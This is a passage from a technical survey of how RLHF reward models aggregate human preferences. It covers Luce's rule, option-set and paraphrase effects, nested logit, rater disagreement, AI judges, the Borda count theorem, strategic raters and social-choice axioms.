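| 0.99 | 50% | 48.4% |

Even unlimited pairwise comparisons could not distinguish these rows.

### How a majority's favourite can lose

Training only on pairs therefore hides the violation but also mostly protects the reward model from it. Xu and colleagues give a thought experiment in which raters choose from three responses instead of two. Of these raters, 60 percent like two equivalent responses, y₁ and y₂, and 40 percent like a third, y₃. The majority choose at random between y₁ and y₂, so the three responses get 30, 30 and 40 percent of the choices.

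A reward model trained with Luce's rule matches these shares by scoring y₃ higher than the other two by ln(4/3), or 0.29. If raters had compared y₁ and y₃ as a pair, y₁ would have won 60 percent of the time and scored higher by ln(3/2), or 0.41. With β at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the first set of scores leads to a policy that produces y₃ about 90 percent of the time, although most raters like it least. With the second set, the policy produces y₃ less than 1 percent of the time. Each rater's choices are consistent, and the violation appears only when the reward model pools them across raters.

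Xu and colleagues generalise this in two propositions, one for two-stage RLHF and one for DPO. Suppose that there are two kinds of response, and that each rater likes one kind and is indifferent between responses of that kind. A share p of raters likes the first kind, which the reference policy produces with probability q. Each set contains K responses drawn independently from that policy, where K is at least 3. The tuned policy's probability of producing the first kind then shrinks to zero as the data grows if

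p < (q − q^K) / (1 − q^K − (1 − q)^K).

The right-hand side is the average share of first-kind responses in sets that contain both kinds. If the reward model scored all responses equally, it would predict that raters choose the first kind at that rate. When raters choose it less often, training lowers its score, even if most of them prefer it.

With pairs, the right-hand side is always one half, so the kind most raters like gets the higher score. The table gives the threshold for larger sets when the reference policy produces the first kind 80 percent of the time.

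| Responses in each set | Share of raters the first kind needs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 66.3% |
| 5 | 70.3% |
| 10 | 77.6% |

The threshold also rises with q, so a starting model that already produces more of what the majority likes is more likely to fail. In simulations with q at 80 percent and a 60 percent majority, policies trained on pairs consistently produced the kind of response the majority liked, while those trained on larger sets produced the other kind.

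The collapse to zero depends on how the propositions weight the KL penalty. The reward's weight grows with the number of comparisons while the penalty's weight stays fixed, so with enough data even a tiny score gap in the wrong direction causes the collapse. If the ratio between the two weights were fixed, the policy would still shift towards the wrong kind, but only by a finite factor.

### The Oppenheimer experiment

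Xu and colleagues also tested the effect on a real reward model, built on the small XXS version of PaLM 2. They used a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give a short answer, and GPT-4 a more informative one. GPT-4 also simulated the raters. The researchers told it to choose as someone who wanted to learn more in 70 percent of cases, and as someone who wanted a concise answer in the rest. It chose a GPT-4 answer about 70 percent of the time, however many answers it was shown.

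One training set had 800 pairs, each with one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. The other had 800 sets of four, each with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The researchers then tested both reward models on 1,000 new pairs. The model trained on pairs predicted the raters' choice about 70 percent of the time, the same accuracy as always preferring GPT-4. The model trained on sets of four was right less than half the time and tended to score GPT-3.5's answer higher.

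The arithmetic is the same as in the thought experiment. GPT-4 wrote 75 percent of the answers in each set of four but won only 70 percent of the choices. If it had won 80 percent, the reward model should have correctly ranked GPT-4 higher, but by only 0.29. An 80 percent win rate in pairs would imply a gap of 1.39.

The experiment shows that the failure can occur in a real network, but not how often it does. Xu and colleagues say other prompts gave similar results but present only this one. They simulated raters with only two kinds of taste and built the three-to-one imbalance into every set. When a developer samples all four responses from one policy, the imbalance varies from prompt to prompt. Xu and colleagues point out that larger choice sets are common when a model suggests several replies to a customer service agent, who picks one.

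As a possible remedy, they suggest converting each choice into several pairwise ones, but caution that this may have its own flaws. Whether it works depends on what the rater provides. The table compares five ways of training on the thought experiment with y₁, y₂ and y₃, assuming unlimited data.

| What raters give | How the model uses it | Score of y₃ minus score of y₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two | Bradley–Terry | −0.41 |
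| Best of three | Luce's rule | +0.29 |
| Best of three | Winner paired with each loser | +0.29 |
| Full ranking | Split into all pairs | −0.41 |
| Full ranking | Plackett–Luce | −0.69 |

Pairing the winner with each loser leaves the error unchanged, because y₃ wins 40 percent of the sets and y₁ only 30 percent. Splitting a full ranking into pairs gives the right answer, because a rater who picks y₂ first still ranks y₁ above y₃. The rankings that Ouyang and colleagues split into pairs therefore avoid the error, but the best-of-four choices that Ziegler and colleagues used can produce it. Fitting whole rankings with Plackett–Luce gets the order right here but overstates the gap.

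Researchers are still developing ways to train on larger sets of responses. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) derives one loss for the best response in a set and another for a ranked list of the top few. The first loss combines Luce's rule with DPO's implicit reward, as does the loss in Xu and colleagues' proposition about DPO, so near-duplicates in a set could cause the same failure.

### Losses that fail even on pairs

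Some methods go wrong even without larger sets of options. Inclusive learning aims to make a policy reflect the preferences in a population. If 60 percent of people like one kind of answer, the policy should produce that kind 60 percent of the time. The method uses each response's probability under the policy as its strength in Luce's rule and adds a KL penalty.

Suppose that raters prefer any response of the first kind to any response of the second in 60 percent of comparisons. Inclusive learning then makes each response of the first kind 1.5 times as probable as each response of the second. But if there are ten ways to write the first kind and m ways to write the second, the policy's total probability of producing the first kind, ignoring the KL penalty, is

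15 / (15 + m).

This probability is 60 percent with 10 paraphrases, 13 percent with 100, and 1.5 percent with 1,000. The number of paraphrases doesn't affect which answer raters prefer, but it changes what the policy produces. The comparison data contain only pairs, whereas a language model chooses from every possible response, and inclusive learning applies Luce's rule to that whole set.

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) has the same weakness. For each comparison, its loss is

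max(0, log[π(y_r|x) / π(y_c|x)] + δ),

plus a KL penalty. The loss falls to zero once the chosen response is e^δ times as probable as the rejected one. With δ at 1 and the same 60 percent majority, each response of the first kind becomes about 2.7 times as probable as each response of the second, so 100 paraphrases of the second kind still outweigh ten of the first. Xu and colleagues proved that under both methods the probability of the more popular kind vanishes as the number of paraphrases of the other kind grows.

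They expect this to favour long answers. If one idea takes about ten words to express and another about a thousand, there are far more ways to write the second, so a policy trained by either method would tend to produce it even if most people prefer the first. They derived this prediction from the theory and did not test it on real language models.

DPO avoids the problem on pairs because it compares each response's probability under the tuned policy with its probability under the reference policy. If the reference policy spreads 20 percent of its probability over 100 paraphrases, the tuned policy rescales that 20 percent as a whole, and the result would be the same with 1,000 paraphrases. The version of preference matching described earlier, which has no reference policy, does not avoid the problem.

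### Option-set effects in AI models

Most recent tests of these effects use AI models instead of people. The appendix of *Pairwise or Pointwise?* describes one with two Llama 3 models as judges. Each judge ranked responses A, B and C from UltraFeedback, then ranked A, B and D. The researchers counted how often replacing C with D reversed the order of A and B.

| Judge | Replaced response listed last | Replaced response listed first |
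|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

The larger judge reversed its choice less often. Both judges reversed more often when the changed response came first, so its position matters as well as its content. Some reversals may just be close calls that would change on any second attempt, and giving the judges the same three responses again would show how many.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports a related problem in language models that answer survey questions. In its illustration, a model asked how important family is assigns a probability of 84 percent to "very important" and 7 percent to "not very important". If the researcher removes the option "not at all important", which had little probability, these become 75 and 15 percent. The odds between the two answers fall from 12:1 to 5:1.

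The most careful test so far separates such shifts from ordinary randomness. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, studied Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of labels and returns a probability for each label. They preregistered their hypotheses and made nearly 300,000 calls. They measured how much adding a third label shifted the log-odds between the correct label and its strongest rival, using only the quarter of texts where both original labels were plausible.

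Every type of added label shifted the log-odds more than repeated calls did. Even an unrelated label that received at most 0.1 percent of the probability typically shifted them by 0.20 to 0.23 on the two main datasets, compared with 0.15 to 0.17 from randomness alone. The shift grew with the number of options, reaching about 1 at 255. A shift of 0.3 can move a probability of 70 percent to 63 or 76 percent. It seldom changes the model's top choice, but it matters to anyone who uses the probabilities as measurements.

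They also added a paraphrase of the wrong label, which plays the same role as the red bus. The table compares the average result with the predictions of Luce's rule and of elimination by aspects.

| | Before | Luce's rule | Elimination by aspects | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 66% | 49% | 66% | 64% |
| Wrong label | 34% | 26% | 17% | 24% |
| Its paraphrase | – | 26% | 17% | 12% |

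As Tversky's theory predicts, the paraphrase took nearly all its share from the wrong label. But it got less than an equal split, so it was only a partial substitute for that label.

Rajput and colleagues compared Jev with Kev-4B, a model that scores each label separately and then normalises the scores, much as a reward model does under Luce's rule. Added labels barely changed Kev-4B's odds, but a paraphrase of the wrong label took a large share of probability from the correct one. A model that reads all the options together can recognise a duplicate, but irrelevant options can also influence it. Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label removed almost all of that influence but made it 8.7 percentage points less accurate.

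The same trade-off probably applies to AI judges that see several responses at once, but this experiment doesn't establish that. It tested one version of one model on sorting short texts into categories, not on judging answers. The labels weren't designed as decoys in Huber's sense, so the results don't show whether the decoy effect occurs. Claude, another AI model, recomputed the main figures as a reviewer, but it had also helped with the study's design and analysis.

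### Nested logit and correlated noise

Economists have had models that handle near-duplicates since the 1970s. The simplest is nested logit, which sorts the options into groups, or nests, and lets the noise be correlated within each nest. *On the Estimation of Multinomial Logit and Nested Logit Models* (2025) splits the resulting probability into the chance of choosing a nest and the chance of choosing an option within it. With a similarity parameter τ between 0 and 1, the value of nest k is

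I_k = ln Σ_{j in k} e^(u_j/τ),

and the probability of choosing option i from nest k is

P(i) = [e^(τ·I_k) / Σ_l e^(τ·I_l)] · [e^(u_i/τ) / e^(I_k)].

The first bracket applies Luce's rule to the nests, and the second applies it to the options within the nest. When τ is 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary Luce rule. As τ approaches 0, the options in a nest compete only with one another.

If the two buses are in one nest and the car is in another, and all three utilities are 0, the share of commuters who drive is 1 / (1 + 2^τ). That is 33 percent when τ is 1, 41 percent when it is 0.5, and close to 50 percent when it is near 0. Adding or removing other options still doesn't change the ratio of choice probabilities for two options in the same nest, but it can now change the ratio for a bus and the car.

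*Beyond Softmax* (2025) places nested logit in a broader family of models that McFadden introduced in 1978. Retail researchers also use nested logit. *Why Customer Choice Models Matter* (2026) applies it to home delivery, where customers first choose between premium and standard time windows and then pick a slot.

Reward modeling does not appear to have adopted nested logit. One obstacle is that somebody has to define the nests. This is easy for buses and cars, but a developer would need to group the responses to every prompt by similarity, and two answers can be alike in content but different in tone. Another is that the data must include sets of different sizes. In Xu and colleagues' thought experiment, the shares of 30, 30 and 40 percent fit τ = 1 with y₃ ahead by 0.29, and fit τ near 0 equally well with y₃ behind by 0.41. The 60 percent win rate in pairs is needed to tell that the second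 is correct.

Correlated normal noise needs no nests, because each pair of options can have its own correlation. The probabilities are hard to compute, as McFadden found, but Cherapanamjeri and colleagues have now proposed the model for reward modeling. They proved that choices among three options determine all the average scores and correlations, apart from an arbitrary zero and unit and any noise common to every option. The proof uses the probability of each ranking of three options, which follows from best-of-three choices and pairwise win rates:

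P(A, then B, then C) = P(B beats C) − P(B is best of three).

This holds because B beats C either when B is the best of the three or when A is best and B second.

A model of 1,000 responses has 499,500 correlations, one for each pair. Estimating them from every possible set of three would take about 166 million sets, but Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' method needs a number of sets that grows roughly with the square of the number of responses instead of the cube. They report that the model predicts individual preferences better on several real datasets, because someone's choice of one item becomes evidence about how much they like similar items. Their theory assumes a fixed list of items, but a language model keeps producing new responses, so a developer would need a network that estimates the correlations from the text, just as a reward model estimates the scores.

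Neither model can reproduce the decoy effect, because both are random utility models. If showing a weak response beside A makes raters like A more, a developer would need to use a model whose scores depend on the other responses shown, or control which responses raters see together.

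## How one reward model combines raters who disagree

A standard reward model also assumes that all raters share one set of utilities. The raters in Ouyang et al. (2022) agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons. Agreement seems to have been lower in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, released the same year. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) had GPT-3.5 relabel some of these comparisons. Its labels matched the originals 63 percent of the time, which they describe as similar to the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its raters.

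More recent figures are similar. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4 percent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 percent of pairs, compared with 50 and 25 percent if they had chosen at random. Agreement was higher on law than on the arts. The paper treats 71.4 percent as a practical ceiling for a model's accuracy, but that ceiling is too low, for the reason given earlier for InstructGPT.

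Raters agree unanimously less often when there are more of them or more labels to choose from. In *SocialArena* (2026), three raters chose among four labels. They all agreed on 39 percent of items and all differed on 8 percent. Random answers would give 6 and 38 percent. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and they all agreed on about a quarter of the turns.

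### Careless answers and different tastes

Asking the same person twice can help separate inconsistent judgments from lasting differences in taste. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and chose the same answer 68 percent of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called an answer "much better" (74 percent) than "slightly better" (59 percent).

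Suppose all raters prefer the same answer in each pair and pick it 80 percent of the time. Two raters will then agree 68 percent of the time, and a rater who judges the same pair twice will repeat their verdict equally often. So agreement of around 70 percent between raters is compatible with identical tastes, unless raters repeat their own verdicts much more often than that. The memory study can't be used to compare these two rates, because its participants judged answers to their own questions.

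Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that widely used datasets rarely ask a rater to judge the same output again. PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses, is a partial exception. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a rater's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave the same chatbot reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

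They classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the rater had no real opinion. Another 14 were constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever catches their attention. For example, one rater gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model a score of 87 the first time and 54 the second, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in the rest of the data.

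Preferences between unfamiliar texts may also be weakly held. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), the experimenter secretly swapped the text people had chosen for the one they had rejected, and people missed 91 percent of the swaps.

Random mistakes shrink the gaps between scores but don't change their order. If raters click on the wrong response a fifth of the time, a 90 percent win rate drops to 74 percent and the estimated gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. This fits another of Wu's results, in which he had to corrupt between a sixth and a third of the labels to halve the reward signal, while accuracy on pairs hardly changed.

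Inconsistency is sometimes less evenly spread. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Some of this may happen because random ratings average near the middle of the scale, which makes very harmful prompts look milder.

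Raters who each answer consistently can also disagree because they understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Asking each of them twice wouldn't reveal this difference. Clearer instructions might resolve it, but not a disagreement about values.

### When AI judges supply the labels

An AI judge applies roughly the same preferences to every comparison, so its labels show much less disagreement than exists among users. If 60 percent of users prefer response A to response B and the judge always picks A, the labels will show a unanimous preference for A.

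In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict on pairs of research ideas 82 percent of the time, while human annotators agreed with each other 44 percent of the time. Most of the difference involved ties, since the annotators gave directly opposing verdicts in only 10 percent of cases and the AI judges in about 7 percent.

AI judges can agree with one another and still be wrong about users. Participants in the memory study compared answers that used their personal information with answers that didn't. Under ordinary instructions for using this information, they preferred the personalised answer in 39 percent of comparisons and the unpersonalised one in 42 percent. An AI judge predicted their clear preferences with 59.6 percent accuracy, little better than always guessing the more common choice, and it favoured personalised answers far more often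 than they did. Collecting more labels from the same judge would tend to average out random mistakes but would repeat this bias.

AI judges also agree less with people on tasks where people agree less with each other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares AI and human coders on 14 text-classification tasks. On the seven tasks where people agreed more, their average reliability was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and nearly all the AI models scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven, people's average reliability was 0.28, and the AI models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The result may not carry over to judging answers, since these tasks involve classifying texts.

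### The Borda count theorem

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's judgment but isn't in the reward model's input. It can be the rater's identity or mood, the instructions the rater followed, or the order in which the responses appeared. A standard reward model receives only the prompt and the response, so it has to combine judgments made in different contexts into one score.

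If raters who disagree compare every pair of responses equally often, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their choices provably ranks the responses by Borda count, which is a response's average probability of winning against the other options. The name comes from a voting method in which candidates earn points for every rival they beat on each ballot.

The proof starts from a property of maximum likelihood that earlier sections used for tournaments. At the best fit, each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins. If r_i is the score of response i and p(i, j) is the share of raters who prefer i to j, then for every i

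Σ_{j≠i} σ(r_i − r_j) = Σ_{j≠i} p(i, j).

The right-hand side is the Borda count of i multiplied by the number of opponents. If A's fitted score is higher than B's, the model gives A a better chance than B against every other response, and a better than even chance against B itself. A's sum on the left is therefore larger than B's, so A's Borda count is larger too. If the two scores are equal, so are the sums and the Borda counts.

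Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove the theorem with a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a unique, finite solution.

### How the majority's first choice can lose

Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. Each rater always follows their own ranking.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
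| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | 0 |

A is the Condorcet winner, because a majority prefers it to each of the others. But B has the highest Borda count, so the model gives B the highest score. The model predicts that A beats B 42 percent of the time and C 78 percent of the time, when the true rate is 60 percent for both. The two errors cancel, so A's predicted average win rate is still correct.

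Tuning magnifies the mistake. With β at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the best policy produces B about 21 times as often as A. Without a KL penalty, the Nash approach described earlier would always produce A.

There is a case for B, since nobody ranks it last, while 40 percent of raters rank A last. But the developer never decided to favour compromise responses over majority favourites, and the reward model's score doesn't show that the model does so.

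### What the theorem requires

The result depends on how often raters compare each pair. In the example, A gets the higher score if they compare A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. If they compare only A with B, A wins 60 to 40.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses a more general condition, in which the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, but some responses can be more common than others. The fitted scores still follow a Borda count, with more weight on common opponents and half a win for each pairing with an identical response. In the example, B wins only if C makes up more than 20 percent of the draws. Whether A or B wins therefore depends on how often the starting policy produces C, which every rater likes less than B.

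Sampling both responses independently from one policy meets this condition. Pairing a strong model's response with a weak model's violates it, as does keeping only pairs with close scores. When the condition fails, the fitted order can differ from the order of the average win rates, as in the earlier example where some responses faced harder opponents.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a model that can give every response any score. Suppose instead that the score is a single weight multiplied by length, and that A, B and C are 200, 100 and 0 words longer than some minimum. The best-fitting scores are then about 1.15 for A, 0.58 for B and 0 for C. A comes first because no value of the weight can put B above both A and C. Real reward models are far more flexible, but they also calculate every score from shared parameters and are trained on most responses only once. The scores the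 theorem describes are the target of training, and a particular model may not reach them.

### Borda count and average utility

A developer might want the reward model to rank responses by their average utility across raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate why with a hypothetical chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Its users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This makes answers slightly better for most students and much worse for those who need the money.

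Suppose 80 percent of users are from high-income families and lose 1 point of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the rest gain 10. Mentioning it raises average utility by 1.2 points. But answers that mention it lose 80 percent of comparisons, so the reward model scores them lower by ln 4, or 1.39. With β at 0.1 and equal starting odds, the tuned chatbot would mention the grant about once in a million answers. If the prompt stated the family's income, the context would no longer be hidden, and the reward model could learn a different score for each group.

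With more than two responses, the score can conflict with average utility even when every pairwise majority agrees with average utility. The table gives two sets of utilities that fit the rankings in the A, B and C example.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: majority's utilities | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Case 1: minority's utilities | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Case 1: average | 6 | 9.4 | 3.6 |
| Case 2: majority's utilities | 10 | 1 | 0 |
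| Case 2: minority's utilities | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Case 2: average | 6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

Raters make the same choices in both cases, so the reward model ranks B first in both. That ranking is right in the first case but badly wrong in the second, even though a majority of raters in the second case prefers the response with the higher average utility in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) also argues that this holds even with unlimited data, and proposes recording how long raters take to choose as evidence of how strongly they feel.

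The Borda count averages each response's position across all the raters' rankings, so a rater's first choice counts the same whether the rater loves it or only narrowly prefers it. This gives too little weight to students who badly need the grant. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

The fitted scores rank responses by average utility when hidden context adds independent random noise to each response's utility, drawn from the same well-behaved distribution for every response. Thurstone's Case V meets this condition, so a rater's passing moods need not change the ranking. A lasting difference between groups of raters usually breaks the condition, because it affects some responses much more than others.

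Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data, where each option is a number between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 are worth their own value to everyone. Those from 0.8 up are worth twice their value to half the raters and nothing to the rest. An option at 0.9 therefore has a higher average utility than one at 0.7, but its Borda count is lower, at 0.5 compared with 0.8. The network's learned scores closely followed the Borda counts.

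They also tested hidden context on Anthropic's data, in which raters had judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. At first the prompt showed which standard applied, so the context wasn't really hidden. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite standard. They trained reward models on each kind of label separately and on both together, then tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

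| Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model still preferred a quarter of the harmful answers, probably because they scored well on helpfulness. The relabelling made the conflict sharper than it was in the original data, so the size of the effect may be different in ordinary training. To address the problem, the researchers predicted a range of scores for each response, a method covered in a later section.

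### Why raters gain by misreporting

Social choice theorists have long known that the Borda count can reward dishonest voters. In the A, B and C example, the majority wants A, but honest answers lead to B. Majority raters already choose A in every comparison that includes it, so they can help A further only by lowering B's score. They can do this by saying they prefer C to B. Once more than a third of them do, B's Borda count drops below A's 0.6 and A wins. The minority can't counter this, because its honest answers already rank B above both rivals and A below both.

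Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that two methods designed for raters with different preferences are vulnerable to a single dishonest rater. In the worst case, that rater can make the tuned policy almost worthless to the group by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about.

They also proved that preventing this completely can greatly reduce average utility. If a method guarantees that honesty is always each rater's best strategy, then by a classic theorem on voting it must either follow one particular rater or choose between two fixed responses. With k raters, its average utility can therefore be as low as 1/k of the best achievable.

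The proposed compromise fits a separate set of weights to each rater's comparisons and takes the median of each weight across raters. If three raters' weights on detail are 1, 2 and 6, the mean is 3 and the median is 2. If the third rater exaggerates their weight to 60, the mean rises to 21 but the median stays at 2. With the median, honesty is approximately the best strategy for raters, provided the policy can vary each feature independently of the others. The method also requires a record of who made each comparison, and enough comparisons from each person to estimate their weights.

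There is little evidence that raters have manipulated a reward model in this way. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters are strategic, and so does *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024), which studies repeated feedback. Hired raters usually have little reason to try, since each supplies a small part of the data and may never use the finished model. The incentive is probably stronger when a company trains on feedback from its own users, especially if an organised group cares how the model answers questions on a particular subject.

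## How well the combined reward serves the raters

When raters disagree, a reward model acts as a voting rule because it combines their judgments into one ranking of the responses. Social choice theorists check whether a voting rule satisfies axioms, which are basic requirements such as never overruling a unanimous group, and calculate how much average utility its choices can lose.

### A response that everyone prefers can score lower

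*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models against two axioms. Pareto optimality requires A to score higher than B if every rater prefers A. Pairwise majority consistency requires the scores to follow a single ranking if the majority preferences on all the pairs fit that ranking.

If raters compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry model that can give each response any score satisfies Pareto optimality. However, it can violate majority consistency, as in the previous section's example, where the majority's first choice scored below a compromise.

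Ge and colleagues studied a more restricted model, in which the score is a weighted sum of a response's features. The last layer of a reward model computes such a sum from features that the rest of the network calculates. The researchers assumed that each rater also has a set of weights, and proved that a Bradley–Terry fit can still violate both axioms, even when every rater gives a complete ranking. The proof also covers the hinge loss and other convex losses.

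In a small example of this, all raters give accuracy a weight of 1. Two-thirds of them also like detail, with a weight of 2, and the rest dislike it, with a weight of −1. Raters always follow their own utilities and compare every pair equally often.

| | Detail | Accuracy | Utility to two-thirds | Utility to one-third | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 8 | −1 | 0.87 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.44 |
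| C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | −0.02 |

D is the same as C but slightly more accurate, so every rater prefers D to C. Yet D gets a lower score than C because the fitted weights are 0.29 on detail and −0.15 on accuracy. Two-thirds of raters prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer A to B, so the best fit puts B's score about halfway between C's and A's. But B has only a third of A's extra detail. A negative weight on accuracy makes up the difference, because B is the least accurate response.

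The gap between C and D is tiny, but the weights also apply to responses that no rater has seen. If two new responses are equally detailed and one is a point more accurate, tuning with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the more accurate one by about 0.2.

Ge and colleagues' own example has six responses. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the proof but say that correcting it leaves the result intact.

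### Larger networks and better-chosen pairs

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that a more flexible reward model does not guarantee Pareto optimality. Pareto optimality still fails on some datasets when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width. Their polynomial counterexamples need more responses as the degree rises, and degree 10 requires 112, placed very precisely. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect this failure in a network with billions of parameters.

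They also found a remedy that changes the data instead of the model. Suppose the differences between compared responses are all the same size and point in every direction of the feature space equally often. The fitted weights are then proportional to the average of the raters' weight vectors, each scaled to the same length. In the example, detail would get a weight of 0.36 and accuracy 0.53, up to a common factor. If every rater prefers one response to another, this average also gives it the higher reward.

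Real comparisons will never be spread so evenly, but the result suggests that developers should look for pairs that differ in unusual ways. Hollender and Kraiczy intend their analysis for training in which each "voter" is a written principle, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Unanimous verdicts are common with three or four principles but rare with thousands of human raters, so violations of Pareto optimality matter less with human raters.

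Majority consistency can fail even with evenly spread data. In the example, the majority would accept a one-point loss of accuracy for one more point of detail, but that trade lowers the reward under the averaged weights. This failure seems a weaker objection to the reward model, because satisfying majority consistency here would mean following two-thirds of the raters on every pair and ignoring the rest.

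### Training on majority verdicts

One way to satisfy majority consistency is to replace the individual verdicts on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting the model. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) says that many prominent developers already do this, treating the minority's verdicts as noise. If the scores are unrestricted, the reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others each beats in majority votes. According to Nasipuri and colleagues, a method published by Xiao and colleagues in 2025 uses majority verdicts this way and satisfies both axioms, assuming unrestricted scores.

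Ge and colleagues proved that a weighted-sum model trained only on majority verdicts can satisfy majority consistency but cannot guarantee Pareto optimality, which requires ranking one response above another whenever every rater prefers it. A majority verdict is the same whether 51 or 100 percent of raters agree with it, so the training data doesn't identify the unanimous pairs.

Their own rule uses both kinds of information. It considers only rankings that respect every unanimous preference, and it fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it finds the responses that some set of weights could put there, given the places already filled, and picks the one with the highest Copeland score. In the example, A beats three responses, B two, D one and C none. The majority's weights produce the order A, B, D, C, so the rule returns it.

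The rule needs to know which response the majority prefers in every pair and which pairs the raters agree on unanimously, but most preference datasets have only one judgment per pair. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating the missing information by sampling or by fitting weights to each rater. The rule also determines only the order of the responses, while KL-penalized tuning depends on the size of the gaps between their rewards. Ge and colleagues present their work as a way to compare methods and don't claim that the rule would produce a better language model.

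Nasipuri and colleagues instead keep the weighted sum and add a separate correction to each response's score, choosing the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. The corrections can't be used on new responses, so a second version also penalises mistakes the weighted sum makes without them. On a dataset with labels from individual raters, the resulting weights broke the axioms 16 percent less often than those of a weighted-sum Bradley–Terry model.

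### Adding responses to the data

Bradley–Terry scores also violate Arrow independence, which requires the order of two responses to depend only on how raters order those two. In the previous section's example, 60 percent of raters rank three responses A, B, C and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. If raters compare only A and B, A scores higher. Adding C to the comparisons puts B first, although no rater has changed their mind about A and B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* produced this kind of reversal in a tuned policy.

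Arrow's theorem shows that some failure of this kind is unavoidable. With three or more options, any method that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking must violate Arrow independence or Pareto optimality, unless it always copies the same person's ranking. Nash learning avoids the reversal in this example because it picks A, which beats both rivals, with or without C. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Nash learning returns probabilities instead of a ranking.

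Language models make the problem worse by producing the same answer in many wordings. Suppose a dataset contains five phrasings of A, four of B and one of C, raters compare every pair equally often, and they choose at random between phrasings of the same answer. A's phrasings then win 55.6 percent of their comparisons and B's win 50 percent, so A scores higher. Adding two more phrasings of C raises A's rate to 56.4 percent and B's to 59.1 percent, so B now scores higher. The ranking of A and B therefore depends on how many phrasings of C the dataset contains, even though every rater thinks C is worse than B.

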